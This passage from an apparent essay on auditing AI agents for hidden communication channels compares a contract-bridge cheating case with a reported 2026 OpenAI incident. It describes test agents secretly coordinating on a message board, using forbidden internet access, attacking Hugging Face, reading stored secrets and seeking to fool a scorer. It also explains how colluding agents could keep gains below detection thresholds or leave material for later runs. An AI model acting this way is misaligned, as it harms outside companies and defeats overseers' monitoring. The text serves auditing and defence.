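With these numbers, the auditor would log more and run a planted-secret test on a pair with a 7% chance of a channel, but would not yet isolate it. Logging should come first, because isolating or suspending agents may destroy evidence of what they were doing. An accusation needs more evidence than the existence of a channel, such as which rule the agents broke and whether anyone designed them to break it.

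The thresholds depend heavily on what the agents could do. If two agents could damage another company's systems within hours, B is very large and even a small chance of a channel may justify suspending them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a rule of this kind, which the company adopted after its agents attacked an outside company. When an automated monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

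By contrast, a more serious accusation should require stronger proof, because it does more harm if the accused is innocent.

### A precedent from contract bridge

Contract bridge is a card game for two pairs of partners who can't see each other's cards. Partners may inform each other through their bids and their choice of cards, but not through the way they play a card. Under the rules, exchanging information by a secret prearranged method is the gravest possible offence. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018) concerns an accusation based mainly on statistics.

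Fantoni and Nunes played for Monaco at the 2014 European championships. Maaijke Mevius, an amateur player, watched videos of six of their thirteen matches and suspected a code in how they placed the opening lead, the first card a defender plays. A vertical card seemed to mean that the player still held an ace, king or queen of that suit, and a horizontal card that they didn't. Kit Woolsey, a professional player, tested a slightly broader version of this code on ten matches and found that it fitted 82 of 85 leads.

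An expert for the European Bridge League then counted 112 leads from all thirteen matches.

| | Card placed vertically | Card placed horizontally |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen ace, king or queen | 42 | 3 |
| None | 5 | 62 |

If the placement had nothing to do with the cards, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 675 billion billion. The League banned the players for five years as individuals and for life as a pair, and they appealed.

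One of their experts objected that the League had tested the code on the same matches that suggested it. To show the danger, he presented another code, supplied by the defence, that he said could be proved from the same data. A League expert answered that even if investigators had considered a million codes, the chance of any fitting so well was below one in 100 million. The League also checked the code on fresh data, which answers the objection well. In the seven matches Mevius hadn't used and some from a 2013 tournament, all 33 vertical leads came with a high card, and only one of the 46 horizontal leads did.

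Another expert for the players accused the League's experts of the prosecutor's fallacy, confusing the chance of the evidence if the players were innocent with the chance that they were innocent given the evidence. The distinction is correct, but the odds here are so extreme that luck is implausible at any reasonable base rate. It matters more whether something other than luck or a code could explain the pattern.

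The panel required "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. It becomes stricter as the charge becomes more serious. The majority decided the League had not met it. At least 15 cards lay diagonally and could have misled the partner, and eight leads contradicted the code. The players' bridge expert found some hands where the code would have been useless and others where the players acted against it. The majority also thought the code conflicted with a legal signalling system the pair used, and noted that the League's own experts accepted they might know only part of the code.

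Some of these reasons are weak arguments against a channel, because a signal can be useful without being perfect. Based on the counts in the table, the card's position gave about 0.61 of the 0.97 bits needed to know whether the player held an unseen high card. The diagonal cards don't explain the pattern either. The League recalculated the odds using only cards that the players' expert had measured as within 10 degrees of vertical or horizontal, and the chance of the result was still about 1 in 19 quadrillion.

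A stronger objection is that in some hands the players acted against the code. The statistics show that the card's position was related to the hidden cards, but not that the partner used it. An auditor of AI agents has the same gap in evidence when messages correlate with a secret but nobody has shown that the receiver responds to them.

The League explained the leads that didn't fit the suspected code as possible attempts to avoid detection. That may happen, but if every mismatch counts as concealment, no data could refute the claim that a code exists. An auditor should decide before the test how many mismatches to allow.

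The panel, which split two to one, still found that the players' unusual behaviour had justified the inquiry and the disciplinary case, according to a summary on the bridge website Neapolitan Club. The European Bridge League's *CAS Judgement released on Fantoni-Nunes appeal* (2018) quotes the panel as saying that its conclusion doesn't mean the players are innocent.

Bridge organizations differed in how they treated the pair. *EBL blijft Fantoni en Nunes weren* (2018), an article in the Dutch bridge magazine IMP, reports that the League kept excluding them from its events after losing the appeal. The website Neapolitan Club reports that the Italian federation's three-year suspension ended after the ruling, but that the American Contract Bridge League upheld its decision to expel them.

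### The 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

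OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several warnings, including some about an earlier message board, but none came from the agents' scores.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
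| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity caused an outage, and monitoring raised an alert | Staff rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the board, and restarted tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the test and connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The alert of 27 June came 22 days before OpenAI began to stop the test. By then staff had direct evidence of a hidden channel, so they didn't need a statistical test. A rule requiring isolation whenever separate agents were found communicating would have applied that day. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

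OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the result may overstate how well the monitors would detect an unfamiliar incident.

### Why the scores gave no warning

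OpenAI says the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". Early on, they had found a way to work out the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not raise their score any further.

Scores might still have revealed the channel if the agents had submitted those answers. Wijk and colleagues believe the answers would have earned a perfect score, and a sudden run of successes on very hard tasks would have stood out. But many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably before they could submit. The incident therefore shows that a large channel can operate without raising scores, but not that an audit of scores would always miss one.

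An auditor could watch the hardest tasks more closely than the rest, because an agent that is stuck has more reason to look for help. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Success on one of them would be alarming, but it wouldn't necessarily mean that agents had communicated. A better model may be able to solve a task that no earlier model has solved. If the task is impossible to solve as intended, a correct answer probably means that the agent cheated, which it can do alone. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. If that share also holds for the 898 tasks, at least 269 were impossible to solve as intended, and models had already produced correct answers to at least 70 of those some other way.

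Running agents in isolation can help separate cheating from communication. If agents succeed only when they share an environment, and others succeed soon after the first one finds an answer, a communication channel becomes much more likely.

The group also made progress that didn't appear in the scores. Wijk and colleagues concluded that it reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. For example, some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after their own runs had ended, which would have been useless to an agent working alone. Wijk and colleagues add that the difficulty of some milestones is hard to judge without further experiments. The agents were looking for a general way to fool the scorer but never found one, and it is unclear how much their coordination helped or distracted them.

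This judgement resembles finding an excess over an isolated baseline, but nobody had measured the baseline. It also rests on more than a thousand very long records, which the investigators analysed largely with AI agents they describe as often unreliable. It is reasonable evidence that the channel made the group more capable, but we can't use it to estimate by how much.

Communication can lower agents' scores. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and several crashed or ended their own runs. An auditor who looked only for unusually high scores would have counted these runs as ordinary failures.

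### Other channels that raise no alarm

Agents may use a channel so rarely that it hardly affects their results. If one agent passes on a planted secret with four possible values in one round out of 100, its partner's success rate rises from 25% to 25.75%, and the auditor needs about 64,000 rounds to detect the difference reliably. Two bidding agents that communicate only before very large auctions might ignore a random test number, and then no number of rounds would reveal the channel. A better test would plant the secret in something they have a reason to share, such as a made-up cost estimate in a realistic auction.

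A channel can also be too weak to detect in any single pair but detectable across many. Suppose 500 separate pairs each play 100 rounds and succeed 26% of the time, one percentage point above the baseline. For one pair, that excess is less than a quarter of a standard error. For all 50,000 rounds together, it is about five standard errors, which luck would very rarely produce. The auditor would then know that some pairs probably communicate, but not which ones. A weak channel can still be harmful, since a bidder can learn from a single bit whether a rival's offer is above or below its own.

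Agents that know how the test works might deliberately keep their gains small to avoid detection. With 1,000 rounds, a 25% limit and a threshold of 0.001, the alarm sounds at 294 successes. Agents that share the secret just often enough to succeed 27% of the time would average 270 successes and set off the alarm in about one test out of 20. The auditor can make this harder by not disclosing the threshold and by carrying evidence forward from one test to the next, as a betting score does.

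Some channels connect agents that never run at the same time. In a separate test on 19 July, agents from another OpenAI model found and used material that earlier agents had left behind. An auditor who compared only agents running together would have missed this connection. Clearing shared storage between runs, after saving a copy as evidence, would help prevent such connections.

The most serious harm may be unrelated to the score. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and that agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. ExploitGym measured neither. An auditor mainly concerned about leaks of confidential data can put a fictitious record in one agent's files and check whether its contents appear in another agent's files, messages or actions. This can reveal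 a leak even if the agents gain nothing from it.
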